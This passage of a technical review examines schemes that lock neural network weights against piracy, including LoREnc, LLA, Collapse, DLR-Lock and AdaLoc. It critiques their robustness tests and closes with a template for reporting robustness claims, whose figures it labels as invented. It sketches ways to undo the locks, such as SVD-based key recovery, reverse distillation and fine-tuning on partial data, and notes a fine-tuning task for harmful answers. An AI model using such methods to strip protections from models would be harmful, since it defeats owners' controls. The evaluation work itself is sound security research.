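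Accuracy fell by an average of only five points across the researchers' seven tests, which hides the 15-point loss on MMLU. An attacker who repairs a model by retraining some of its layers could similarly end up with one that writes fluent text but has much less knowledge.

A recovery test should report, separately for each ability, the share of lost performance that the attacker recovers, starting from the locked model's score. It should include the task that the attacker trains on and several that the attacker's data don't cover. An attacker who wants a customer-service bot may need only the trained task, while one who wants to resell a general assistant needs the others too. For image generators, the evaluator should measure how well images match their prompts, how realistic they are and how much they vary, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

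### LoREnc and the leading part of each matrix

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, lock generative models by removing the most influential part of each weight matrix. A technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece is a column $u_i$ times a row $v_i^{\top}$, multiplied by a number $\sigma_i$ that gives its size. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. The owner subtracts the first few, four by default, and publishes what is left. This requires no retraining or data.

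Authorised users run the model with task-specific LoRA matrices, called adapters. The owner adds the pieces missing from the published weights to each adapter, then removes the four largest pieces of the combined adapter, keeps them in a TEE as the key, and publishes the rest. Adding the key and the published adapter to the published weights gives exactly the original model with its original adapter.

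Ahn and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that generates images from text. They used CLIP to score how well the images matched 100 captions. The lock lowered the average CLIP score from 0.267 to 0.118, and the images lost all recognisable structure. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on 100 to 100,000 samples. They did the same to a version locked with NNSplitter, which had altered 2,295 weights. The table gives CLIP scores, with recovered shares calculated from them in brackets:

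| Lock | Locked | 100 samples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 0.187 | 0.240 (66%) | 0.267 (100%) | 0.267 (100%) | 0.251 (80%) |
| LoREnc, 1 piece removed | 0.125 | 0.146 (15%) | 0.193 (48%) | 0.242 (82%) | 0.249 (87%) |
| LoREnc, 4 pieces | 0.118 | 0.137 (13%) | 0.159 (28%) | 0.211 (62%) | 0.231 (76%) |
| LoREnc, 16 pieces | 0.127 | 0.129 (1%) | 0.147 (14%) | 0.201 (53%) | 0.220 (66%) |
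| LoREnc, 64 pieces | 0.132 | 0.125 (−5%) | 0.135 (2%) | 0.169 (27%) | 0.187 (41%) |

All four versions of LoREnc do about the same damage before the attack, yet the share recovered with 100,000 samples ranges from 41% to 87%. The locked score therefore poorly predicts how hard a model is to repair. Removing more pieces makes the model harder to repair but also makes it slower. On a smartphone, the part of the model the researchers timed ran 0.2% slower with four pieces removed, 19% slower with 16 and 28% slower with 64.

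Ahn and colleagues conclude that LoREnc consistently prevents meaningful recovery and that performance stays far below the original even with 100,000 samples. A recovered share of 76% is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The original model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.032, presumably across captions, so the attacked model's average is only about one standard deviation lower. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one in eight of the original model's images match their captions no better than the attacked model's typical image does. Someone would have to look at the images to judge whether a pirate could sell them.

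Every run also lasted only one epoch with a batch size of 32, so the attacker made 4 updates with 100 samples, 32 with 1,000, 313 with 10,000 and 3,125 with 100,000. As with the image classifiers, the higher scores may come as much from more updates as from more data. An attacker with 1,000 samples could train on them for a hundred epochs, but the test doesn't show how much performance that would recover.

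NNSplitter's fall from 0.267 to 0.251 at 100,000 samples probably has little to do with the lock. The model had already recovered completely after 32 updates, and the longer run may have begun to damage it, perhaps because the learning rate was unsuitable or the images were poorer than those in the original training. Fine-tuning the unlocked model in the same way would show whether this is right. If it also fell to 0.251, this recipe could not have raised LoREnc above that score, and LoREnc would have recovered 85% of what was achievable. An attacker can stop early in any case, so the NNSplitter lock fails with 1,000 samples even though the score falls with longer training.

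The comparison still supports the claim that LoREnc is harder to repair than NNSplitter, at least with this recipe. But NNSplitter did much less damage before fine-tuning, and its designers built it for classifiers. The test also has no public-start baseline. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stands in for a private model here, so the baseline would be another public image generator fine-tuned on the same samples, which a real attacker could also try.

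The most important missing test is one that exploits the way the lock works. Take a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and suppose that the original matrix is invertible. After the owner removes four pieces, the matrix turns any input along $v_1$ to $v_4$ into zero, and its outputs never have a component along $u_1$ to $u_4$. An attacker can find both sets of directions by running SVD on the published matrix and looking for the four pieces of size zero. The missing part must then have the form

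$$L = U M V^{\top}$$

where the attacker knows $U$ and $V$, and $M$ is a 4 × 4 matrix. That leaves 16 numbers to learn per layer, compared with 7,984 for a rank-4 change in unknown directions. Even with 64 pieces removed there would be only 4,096. Rounding the published weights would blur the zeros, and a matrix that isn't square leaves more unknowns. Still, an evaluator should try this before fine-tuning every weight in the model.

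Ahn and colleagues also locked two language models, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3. They did not report fine-tuning attacks on either model, so these figures measure only the initial loss of performance.

### Spectral DeTuning

LoREnc's designers ran a second attack, Spectral DeTuning, which Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen published in 2024. It applies when a developer keeps a foundation model private but releases several fine-tuned versions, each with its own LoRA adapter merged into the weights. Every version then has the form

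$$W_k = W + B_k A_k$$

with the same $W$ and a different low-rank addition. The attacker starts with a guess at $W$, such as the average of the released matrices, and subtracts it from each version. The largest pieces of each difference serve as an estimate of that version's adapter. Subtracting the estimated adapters and averaging again gives a better $W$, and the attacker repeats the process. Ahn and colleagues ran 300 rounds and gradually raised the assumed rank of the adapters from 1 to 32.

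The attack's score was the logarithm of the squared difference between the estimated and true weights. This error stayed high against LoREnc no matter how many adapters the attacker collected, but not when the owner used a random key or one derived only from the adapter.

This result follows from the design, because Spectral DeTuning finds what the released versions have in common and LoREnc has removed the leading pieces from all of them. Collecting more versions therefore cannot recover those pieces. The attack would be more dangerous if someone captured the fully restored weights for several tasks, because those contain $W$. Ahn and colleagues exclude leaked keys from their threat model. A large weight error is also weak evidence that a model is useless, since very different weights can produce equally good images.

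### LLA and its untested claim about fine-tuning

According to *LLA*, HPNN's sign reversals only slightly reduced the performance of four large language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters in most set-ups. LLA instead targets outliers, a few internal values that are much larger than the rest and have an unusually strong influence on the output.

The owner locks a single feed-forward module near the start of the model, where outliers first appear. The module expands each token's list of numbers, applies a simple function to every entry, and then shrinks it with a second weight matrix. To choose neurons in the expanded layer, the owner runs random inputs through the model, finds the outputs whose average size is more than five times the mean, and ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to those outputs.

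The owner then rearranges the rows of the second matrix in a secret order, within groups of 16. An authorised accelerator, the chip that runs the model, shuffles the neurons' values in the same way, so it multiplies each value by the right row, while any other chip uses the wrong rows. Before the shuffle, a fixed mathematical rotation spreads the outliers evenly over all the protected neurons. Without this rotation, an attacker could recover most of the performance by finding the right places for only a few critical neurons.

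LLA tests whether an attacker can recover the key by gradient descent, using the outputs of an authorised device. Each attack had two hours, and the paper reports the best of three attempts. The attack put at most 86% of the neurons in the right place when the owner protected 256 of them, and at most 38% when the owner protected 8,192. When HPNN's sign reversals replaced the shuffles, the same kind of attack recovered the whole key for one model.

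They did not run a fine-tuning attack. They state, without giving measurements, that training with a wrong key can require more resources than training from scratch. This seems unlikely for a general-purpose model, because every weight outside one module is intact. With 2,048 protected neurons in their smallest model, the lock misplaces 2,048 rows of 3,072 weights each, or about 6.3 million of the model's 4 billion weights. An attacker could freeze the rest and retrain only those.

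An attacker could train even fewer numbers by targeting the secret shuffles. Each shuffle is a linear operation on 16 values, so a trainable 16 × 16 matrix can represent it, and 128 groups need only 32,768 numbers. The designers' gradient attack trained nearly the same numbers, but it pushed each column towards a single position and rounded the result to a valid shuffle at the end. An attacker doesn't need a valid shuffle, so leaving the matrices unrounded and then fine-tuning them together with the misplaced rows might work even if few neurons end up in their original places.

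The designers acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could replace the whole protected module by distillation. They don't estimate how much computing power that would take, which an owner would need to know.

### Language models with scrambled or masked weights

The Collapse attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* almost completely restored a locked CIFAR-100 model and did equally well on language models. The paper covers six ways of altering the weights that an owner exposes outside a TEE, including NNSplitter's sparse changes, LoRO's low-rank masks, and shuffling or rescaling the columns of each matrix. The attacker again has at most 1% of the task's data.

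These are the results for LoRO on some of the language tasks. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive:

| Model and task | Attacker's examples, at most | Fine-tuning the locked weights | Public-start baseline | Collapse | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 3,930 | 32.13% | 45.80% | 84.86% | 84.67% |
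| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 3,930 | 33.79% | 72.36% | 89.26% | 91.41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 670 | 48.24% | 51.17% | 93.75% | 94.14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 670 | 52.15% | 69.53% | 96.88% | 96.68% |

Fine-tuning the locked weights left every model close to chance. The other five locks gave similar results. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 40% against each lock, compared with 62.5% for the public-start baseline and at least 90% for Collapse. An evaluator who ran only ordinary fine-tuning and ignored the baseline would have concluded that all six locks were robust.

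Changing the masks regularly makes a model more vulnerable to Collapse, although some owners do it so that an attacker never sees the same version for long. In the simplest case, two versions of a matrix contain the same true weights and different low-rank masks. Subtracting one version from the other cancels the weights and leaves only the difference between the masks, which reveals the few directions in which they lie. The true weights are exposed in all other directions, and a second pair of versions, with masks in different directions, reveals the rest. Collapse uses a more elaborate method based on this idea, which also handles shuffled and rescaled columns. In three runs on BERT-Base, it aligned all the columns correctly and recovered the masks almost exactly.

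The public-start baseline again looks weak. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 69.53% on SST-2 with up to 670 examples. In the work on DLR-Lock, an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 90% on the same task after 29 updates at a batch size of 32, or about 930 reviews. The difference in data seems too small to explain the gap. A better baseline would reduce Collapse's gain on SST-2 to perhaps a few points, but its gain on MNLI would probably remain larger than that.

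On average, the stronger scheme that the paper proposes held Collapse to the public-start baseline, but with Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2, the attack still beat that baseline by nearly 16 points. Either the scheme leaks something useful or the baseline was too low, and the average doesn't show that the weights are safe in either case.

All these tasks are classification tasks, even for the Qwen models, which normally generate text. Since Collapse restores most of the original weights, the stolen models can probably still generate text, but nobody measured this. An attack that instead relearned whole layers from 670 film reviews could reach the same accuracy but lose the model's other abilities.

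### Why reversible changes to the weights fail as locks

DLR-Lock leaves the model working for everyone but increases the computing resources needed to fine-tune it for a new use. Sakamoto and colleagues first considered a less resource-intensive method based on symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's outputs exactly the same.

Dividing all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without biases by 100 and multiplying those in the next by 100 doesn't change the network's output. But it makes training harder, because a small change to the first layer now has 100 times the effect on the output. For a simple problem with two matrices, Sakamoto and colleagues prove that scaling by a factor $a$ makes the condition number grow at least in proportion to $a^4$, which is a factor of 100 million for $a = 100$. The condition number measures how unevenly the loss responds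 to changes in different directions. Plain gradient descent was stable only at the smallest learning rate they tried, and stalled far from the solution.

An attacker can undo this scaling in seconds by comparing the sizes of the layers and rebalancing them. In the same experiment, Adam, a standard training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, reached the solution at every learning rate even without rebalancing, though the scaling slowed it down.

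*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also shows that an attacker can undo the effect of shrinking weights by raising the learning rate. In one experiment, the defender multiplies a frozen matrix by a small number $s$, and the attacker trains another matrix that receives its output. This multiplies both the gradient and the effect of a given update on the model's output by $s$, so training slows by a factor of $1/s^2$. The attacker can cancel this exactly by dividing the learning rate by $s^2$. With $s = 0.00001$, the learning rate rises from 0.1 to a billion, and training follows the same path as it would without the defense. Only $s = 0$ stops this attack, because the gradient is then zero.

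A defender could also insert an invertible matrix between two consecutive linear layers, and its inverse next to it:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)$$

The attacker doesn't have to find $A$. Multiplying the two published matrices cancels it, and SVD splits the product into two new, well-balanced matrices.

The same kinds of symmetry can protect a model if the owner withholds half of the change. With LLA, the owner publishes the rearranged rows but keeps the matching shuffle in the chip, so the file doesn't contain what would cancel the rearrangement. A file that has to work for everyone must contain both halves.

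Sakamoto and colleagues also tried to find hard-to-train weights by optimisation instead of by a known formula. They trained a small digit classifier to keep its outputs the same while moving its weights far away or making its loss more sensitive to them. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, but no run came close to what simple rescaling achieves, even though rescaling proves that such weights exist. A defender who uses gradient descent to find these weights faces the same obstacles as the attacker.

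### DLR-Lock and the cost of fine-tuning

DLR-Lock changes the architecture. It replaces each feed-forward block with a long chain of thin layers, each of which makes a small addition to its input:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i U_i\, \sigma\!\left(V_i\, \mathrm{norm}(h_i)\right)$$

Here $V_i$ compresses the token's numbers into a short list, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, $U_i$ expands the list, and $\alpha_i$ is a trained number. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each token has 1,024 numbers, the short list has 32, and the chain has 141 layers. The total parameter count stays about the same.

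Running the model requires only the current $h_i$, but training must store values from every layer to compute the derivatives. For each token, this is about 3,136 numbers per layer, or 442,000 per chain. The block it replaces is only 3,072 neurons wide and has no chain. An attacker can save memory by storing fewer values and recomputing the rest, which increases the arithmetic by a third.

The owner trains each chain to imitate its original block, then trains all of them together to match the full model's output. Besides the losses on MMLU and other tests, locking also makes the model slower for legitimate users. Even with specially written code, the locked 8-billion-parameter model took 2.35 times as long to process prompts of 1,024 tokens and 1.22 times as long for prompts of 32,768.

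The lock's strength, measured by the adaptation cost that Sakamoto and colleagues define, depends heavily on whether one counts tokens, arithmetic or GPU time. On Wikipedia text, the ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model had a 4.8-fold advantage in tokens, 6.4-fold in arithmetic because of the recomputation, and 109-fold in GPU time. The GPU-time figure includes slow, unoptimised code that a determined attacker could improve. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the three figures were 10, 13.3 and 189.

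The task matters just as much. These are the results for the models that the researchers trained from scratch:

| Fine-tuning task | Extra data, 0.6B model | Extra data, 8B model | Extra GPU time, 0.6B | Extra GPU time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.5× | 2.4× | 62× | 40× |
| Following instructions | 5.2× | 1.5× | 47× | 17× |
| Harmful answers | 3.2× | 1.9× | 39× | 17× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8× | 1.6× | 48× | 28× |
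| Program code | 1.5× | 1.6× | 40× | 27× |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.0× | 0.9× | 29× | 15× |

The time columns compare the two models at the same result, except in the rows for instructions and harmful answers, where they compare each model at its own best result. In the film-review test, the locked model reached 90% accuracy after almost the same number of updates as the ordinary one, which a test on Wikipedia text alone would not have shown. The researchers suggest that a language model already separates positive from negative reviews, so the attacker has little to change in the replaced layers.

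Sakamoto and colleagues varied the length of the chain from 142 layers to one, and all the locked models levelled off at about the same loss on Wikipedia text. Length therefore mattered less than the design suggests, although longer chains still require more memory and time from the attacker. The researchers attribute the remaining resistance to the mismatch between the new layers and the original blocks. Another possible cause is that the imitation training lost knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise build on. Training fresh blocks of the original design to imitate the old ones, and then fine-tuning that model, would help separate the two explanations.

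The researchers tested several adaptive attacks on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training only LoRA adapters on the attention layers, which DLR-Lock does not change, gave a best loss of 2.638 on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.499 for fine-tuning the whole locked model and 2.337 for fine-tuning the ordinary model. They also kept the learning rate constant, in case its usual decline had limited the locked model's training, but the locked model's loss still remained higher than the ordinary model's.

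Reverse distillation is the most serious threat. The attacker trains ordinary feed-forward blocks to imitate the chains, producing a model without the lock. The smallest run to reach the best range of results took $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ to lock the model and about a fiftieth as much for one fine-tuning run on the ordinary model. The attack worked less well without the text the owner used for locking. With the same large budget, perplexity reached 15.20 with that text and 15.70 with a different public web collection.

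Unlocking a model of this size costs very little money, although Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that it is not cheap. Their conclusion is true relative to a single fine-tuning run. A GPU that sustains $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about ten hours, for roughly $30 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give. Running the locked model to produce the training targets would add to that cost, as would a full recovery, since perplexity was still falling when the runs ended. But even at ten times the price, one person could pay for it and give the unlocked model to everyone else.

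## Judging and reporting a robustness claim

Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc to lock models that their owners update often. They report that an attacker who has every locked weight and fine-tunes on up to 20% of the training data recovers at most 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. Authorised users get 92.60%, 91.26% and 88.88%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that fine-tuning barely works against AdaLoc.

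### How AdaLoc works

AdaLoc locks a model as CoreLocker does, by zeroing the 5% of filters or neurons with the largest weights. The positions and original values of these weights are the key, which stays in a TEE. When the owner adapts the model to a new task, training changes only the key weights. The other 95% of the model, which is public, stays the same, so the owner only has to send out a new key.

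Wang and colleagues chose a 5% key after trying keys of 1 to 10%. Smaller keys were enough for CIFAR-10 but not for harder datasets. On most image tasks, authorised users lose little performance by training only the key instead of every weight. A ResNet-152, for example, lost 3 points on CIFAR-10. The loss can be larger for text. One language model lost 8.3 points on TweetEval, a test of judging the sentiment of tweets.

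There is good evidence that the lock disables an unrepaired model. Removing the key cut accuracy to about chance on every image dataset. It also cut a vision transformer's accuracy from 81.4% to 1.2% on CIFAR-100, and a language model's from 87.2% to 25.3% on a four-class news task.

### What the paper discloses about the attack

The threat model lets the attacker fine-tune, distil or prune the locked model, insert small trainable layers, and use the limited data in any way, but the test is much narrower. A single paragraph gives the data limit, the three datasets and the three scores. It omits the learning rate, the number of epochs, the number of runs and any results for less than 20% of the training data. Wang and colleagues call the scores "worst-case" without explaining whether they mean the worst of several runs, models or dataset sizes. They also give no baseline for training from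 scratch or starting from a public model. They promise to release their code and configuration files, so an auditor should look there for the missing settings.

The AdaLoc paper reports no other attack and relies instead on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker, which doesn't cover retraining. AdaLoc's own theorem doesn't cover it either. The theorem shows that zeroing the largest 5% of the weights lowers an upper bound on the variance of the output by at least 5% per layer, which leaves at most 8% of the bound after 50 layers. But a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores in proportion would not change any predictions. The measured accuracies are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the lock works.

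The paper also argues that reconstructing the missing weights is infeasible, but a fine-tuning attacker doesn't need their exact values. To support the argument, the paper cites an estimate from work on a different lock that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years.

### What the same data give without the locked model

Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *HyperCore*, trained randomly initialised ResNet-18s on random subsets of CIFAR-10 with correct labels. With 10,000 images, the models reached 87.1% accuracy, give or take half a point. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) provides a similar curve of accuracy against subset size for CIFAR-100.

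| Dataset | Attack on AdaLoc, up to 20% of the data | From scratch, 20% of the data | Images that match the attack from scratch | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 28.3% | – | – | 92.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 87.1% | 50 to 250 | 91.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.1% | 35.6% | about 200 | 88.88% |

The CIFAR-10 attacker could have scored 30.8% without the locked model by training a new network on only 250 of the 10,000 images. There is no matching curve for Fashion-MNIST, but 20% of its training set is 1,200 images per class, and a new network trained on those would almost certainly score far above 28.3% on the test set.

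The CIFAR-10 baseline doesn't depend on a lucky choice of images. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (Schuller and Ganacim, 2026) notes that more elaborate ways of choosing images do not consistently beat random selection. *PruneFuse* (2026) reports about 88% for a different network trained on a fifth of the labels.

The CIFAR-100 baseline is less certain because it depends heavily on the training recipe. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports about 41% for a ResNet-50 trained on 10% of the data, more than the 35.6% in the table. An attacker would use the better recipe, so the true gap is probably wider than the one in the table.

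Starting from a public model raises the baseline further. Wang and colleagues started all their image models from public ImageNet weights, so an attacker could do the same. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that starting from ImageNet weights gave higher accuracy than random initialisation in 189 of 192 combinations of dataset and model. On CIFAR-10, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Scarce Annotations* (2019) reports 96.56% accuracy for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on all the labels, and 93.12% with ten labels per class plus unlabelled images. Fine-tuning such a model on 10,000 labelled images should therefore give between 87% and 97%.

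Since the attacker can always ignore the locked weights, the best accuracy $A^*$ that the attacker can reach must satisfy

$$A^* \ge \max\left(A_{\text{attacked}},\ A_{\text{scratch}},\ A_{\text{public}}\right)$$

On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 images, $A^*$ is at least 87.1% regardless of the lock, so the 26.6% scored by one training recipe cannot be the attacker's limit. The recovered share of only 20% looks excellent for the owner, but the gain over baseline is about −60 points.

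The comparison also shows that 20% is too much data for a useful test on CIFAR-10. With 20%, a model trained from scratch comes within 4.2 points of AdaLoc's authorised accuracy, so an attacker has little to gain from the locked weights. With 500 images, training from scratch gives 36.7%, which leaves far more room to measure whether the locked weights help.

### Why the lock may still be sound

A failed attack is weak evidence of how strong a lock is. Poor tuning probably explains part of the low scores in the attack on AdaLoc. When *Image Classification with Small Datasets* retuned four published baselines for datasets with 30 to 50 images per class, its results were about 3, 9, 19 and 29 points higher than the published ones. A gap of 60 points suggests a more basic problem than poor tuning. The attack on CoreLocker reached 34 to 40% on CIFAR-10 with half as many images, although on a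 different network.

Three more runs would narrow down the cause. The evaluator should keep the attack's code, settings and 10,000 images, and change only the starting weights:

- Random weights test the recipe. If they also end near 27%, the code or the settings are at fault.
- Public ImageNet weights give the public-start baseline for this recipe.
- The locked weights with small random values in place of the zeros test whether the dead filters were the obstacle.

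If the first two runs do well and the third does badly, the surviving weights are a poor starting point for this recipe. That would be some evidence in AdaLoc's favour.

The lock's design provides a better argument for it. Because the other 95% of the weights stay frozen during adaptation, almost everything the model learns from the new data should end up in the key. If the owner starts from a public model, the exposed weights are ones that anyone can download. TEESlice relies on the same principle. An attacker can replace the zeros with the public values and fine-tune the result, but this is the same as the public-start baseline. The attacker might then reach 90% on CIFAR-10 without learning anything from the owner's file, and both AdaLoc's low scores and a critic's high ones would be irrelevant.

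An auditor would have to check whether the exposed part includes the new output layer, which is needed to move a model from ten classes to a hundred, or the stored averages in the normalisation layers, which may change during adaptation. Either would carry information from the private data. The argument also fails if the owner trained the original model on private data before choosing the key, because the frozen 95% then contains what the model learned from that data.

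In that case, the visible zeros become a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that an owner can instead draw the key at random from the top 10 or 15% of filters, but the zeros still mark the chosen filters, and authorised accuracy for ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100 falls by 8 to 11 points.

### The case for limited claims

Defenders can reasonably object that this standard is too strict for a commercial lock, which only has to make piracy unprofitable. Suppose a company sells a fault classifier to factories for $3,000 a year, and a pirate needs 480 labelled photographs to repair a stolen copy. At $20 a label, the repair costs $9,600. No single factory would pay that to avoid one year's fee, whereas copying an unlocked file costs nothing. The argument is weaker against a reseller, who could spread the $9,600 over 50 factories at $192 each. An owner who relies on this argument should say which kind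 of pirate the lock is meant to stop.

A partly repaired model may also be worthless. If the original is wrong on 4% of parts and the repaired copy on 22%, a factory might prefer a human inspector. For that use, an attack has failed if the copy stays below the owner's target accuracy, even if the attacker gained something from the locked weights. Other uses may have different targets. Wang and colleagues list making adversarial examples among the abuses they want to prevent, and even the less accurate copies stolen from DarkneTZ worked very well for that purpose.

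Defenders are also right that no finite number of failed attacks can prove a lock secure, so demanding such proof would rule out every lock, including good ones. But it is fair to expect designers to run attacks that at least match the baselines, and to limit their claims to what they tried. Critics should likewise claim only what they have shown. The audit above shows that AdaLoc's test was weak, but it doesn't show that the lock can be broken.

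### A reporting template

ModelLock shows why the attacker's knowledge needs to be described with particular care. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the image generator and its settings but not the prompt. They also let the owner modify the generator with one of the many LoRA adapters on public websites, and assume that the attacker doesn't know which one. Guessed prompts unlocked an average accuracy of only 37.19% with an adapter, compared with more than 60% without one. The result therefore depends on whether the choice of adapter counts as part of the key. Since anyone can download these adapters, the secrecy of that choice depends on how many plausible ones an attacker would have to try.

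The example below describes an imaginary lock on a classifier of welding faults. All its numbers are invented.

| Item | Example entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Protected model | ResNet-50 with 12 classes, started from public weights and trained on 40,000 private photographs |
| Accuracy | 96.0% with the key, 8.5% without it; chance is 8.3% |
| Lock and key | The lock sets the largest 5% of filters to zero; the key is their original values |
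| Attacker has | The locked file, any public model and 120 to 1,920 labelled training photographs, but no working copy |
| Attacker knows | Everything except the original values of the zeroed weights |
| Attacker's target | 90% accuracy |
| Baselines | Training from scratch and fine-tuning a public model, with the same images and search budget as the attack |
| Search budget | 100 GPU-hours and 60 settings for each sample of photographs |
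| Repeats | Five samples at each size and three seeds per sample; held-out attacker images decide which seed to test |
| Attacks, with 480 photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning, 71.0%; sparse correction, 74.6%; refilling the zeros from the public model, training those weights and then all the others, 78.3% |
| Not tried | Querying a working copy; attacking the TEE |

The data curve shows the strongest attack's average results at each data size, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain. These numbers are also invented.

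| Photographs | Share of training set | From scratch | Public start | Strongest attack | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.3% | 31.0% | 58.3% | 60.1% | 1.8 ± 4.0 |
| 480 | 1.2% | 52.4% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 5.1 ± 2.0 |
| 1,920 | 4.8% | 74.1% | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 ± 1.1 |

To find the uncertainty, the evaluator subtracts the baseline from the attack separately for each sample. An easy sample raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. Suppose that the five gains with 480 photographs are 3.1, 6.4, 4.2, 7.0 and 4.8 points. Their mean is 5.1 and their standard deviation $s$ is 1.6. For five samples, the 95% interval is

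$$5.1 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 5.1 \pm 2.0$$

where 2.78 is the standard multiplier for so few samples. This covers the luck of the attacker's images and seeds. If the test set is small, the evaluator should add the error that comes from its images as well.

With 120 photographs, the interval includes zero, so the test gives no good evidence that the locked weights help the attacker. With 480, they do help. The attacker reaches 78.3%, and someone fine-tuning the public model would need roughly 860 photographs to match that, so the locked weights save the attacker about 380 labels, or $7,600 at $20 each. An owner who tested only ordinary fine-tuning would have missed this leak, because that attack scored 2.2 points below the public-start baseline. The owner can still report that the attacker misses the 90% target at every size tested.

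### Three ways to word the claim

The owner of the imaginary classifier might write:

> The lock is robust to fine-tuning attacks.

No test could support this sentence, because it covers every attacker, every amount of data and every method. A more specific version is still too strong:

> An attacker with 4.8% of the training data cannot recover more than 87.3% accuracy.

This turns the average score of the best attack tried into a limit on all attacks. Some of the evaluator's own runs presumably exceeded it. If the best of them reached 88.6%, the results would support this version:

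> We tested attackers who had 1,920 labelled photographs and 100 GPU-hours, and who knew everything about the lock except the original weights. The strongest of three attacks averaged 87.3%, which is 1.9 ± 1.1 points better than fine-tuning a public model. No run reached 90%. We did not test attackers who can query a working copy.

AdaLoc's published results support a shorter claim:

> Without the key, the model performs at about chance. One fine-tuning attack using up to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data reached 26.6% accuracy. That is about 60 points below a new model trained on the same amount of data, so we do not yet know how hard it is for an attacker to restore the model's performance.
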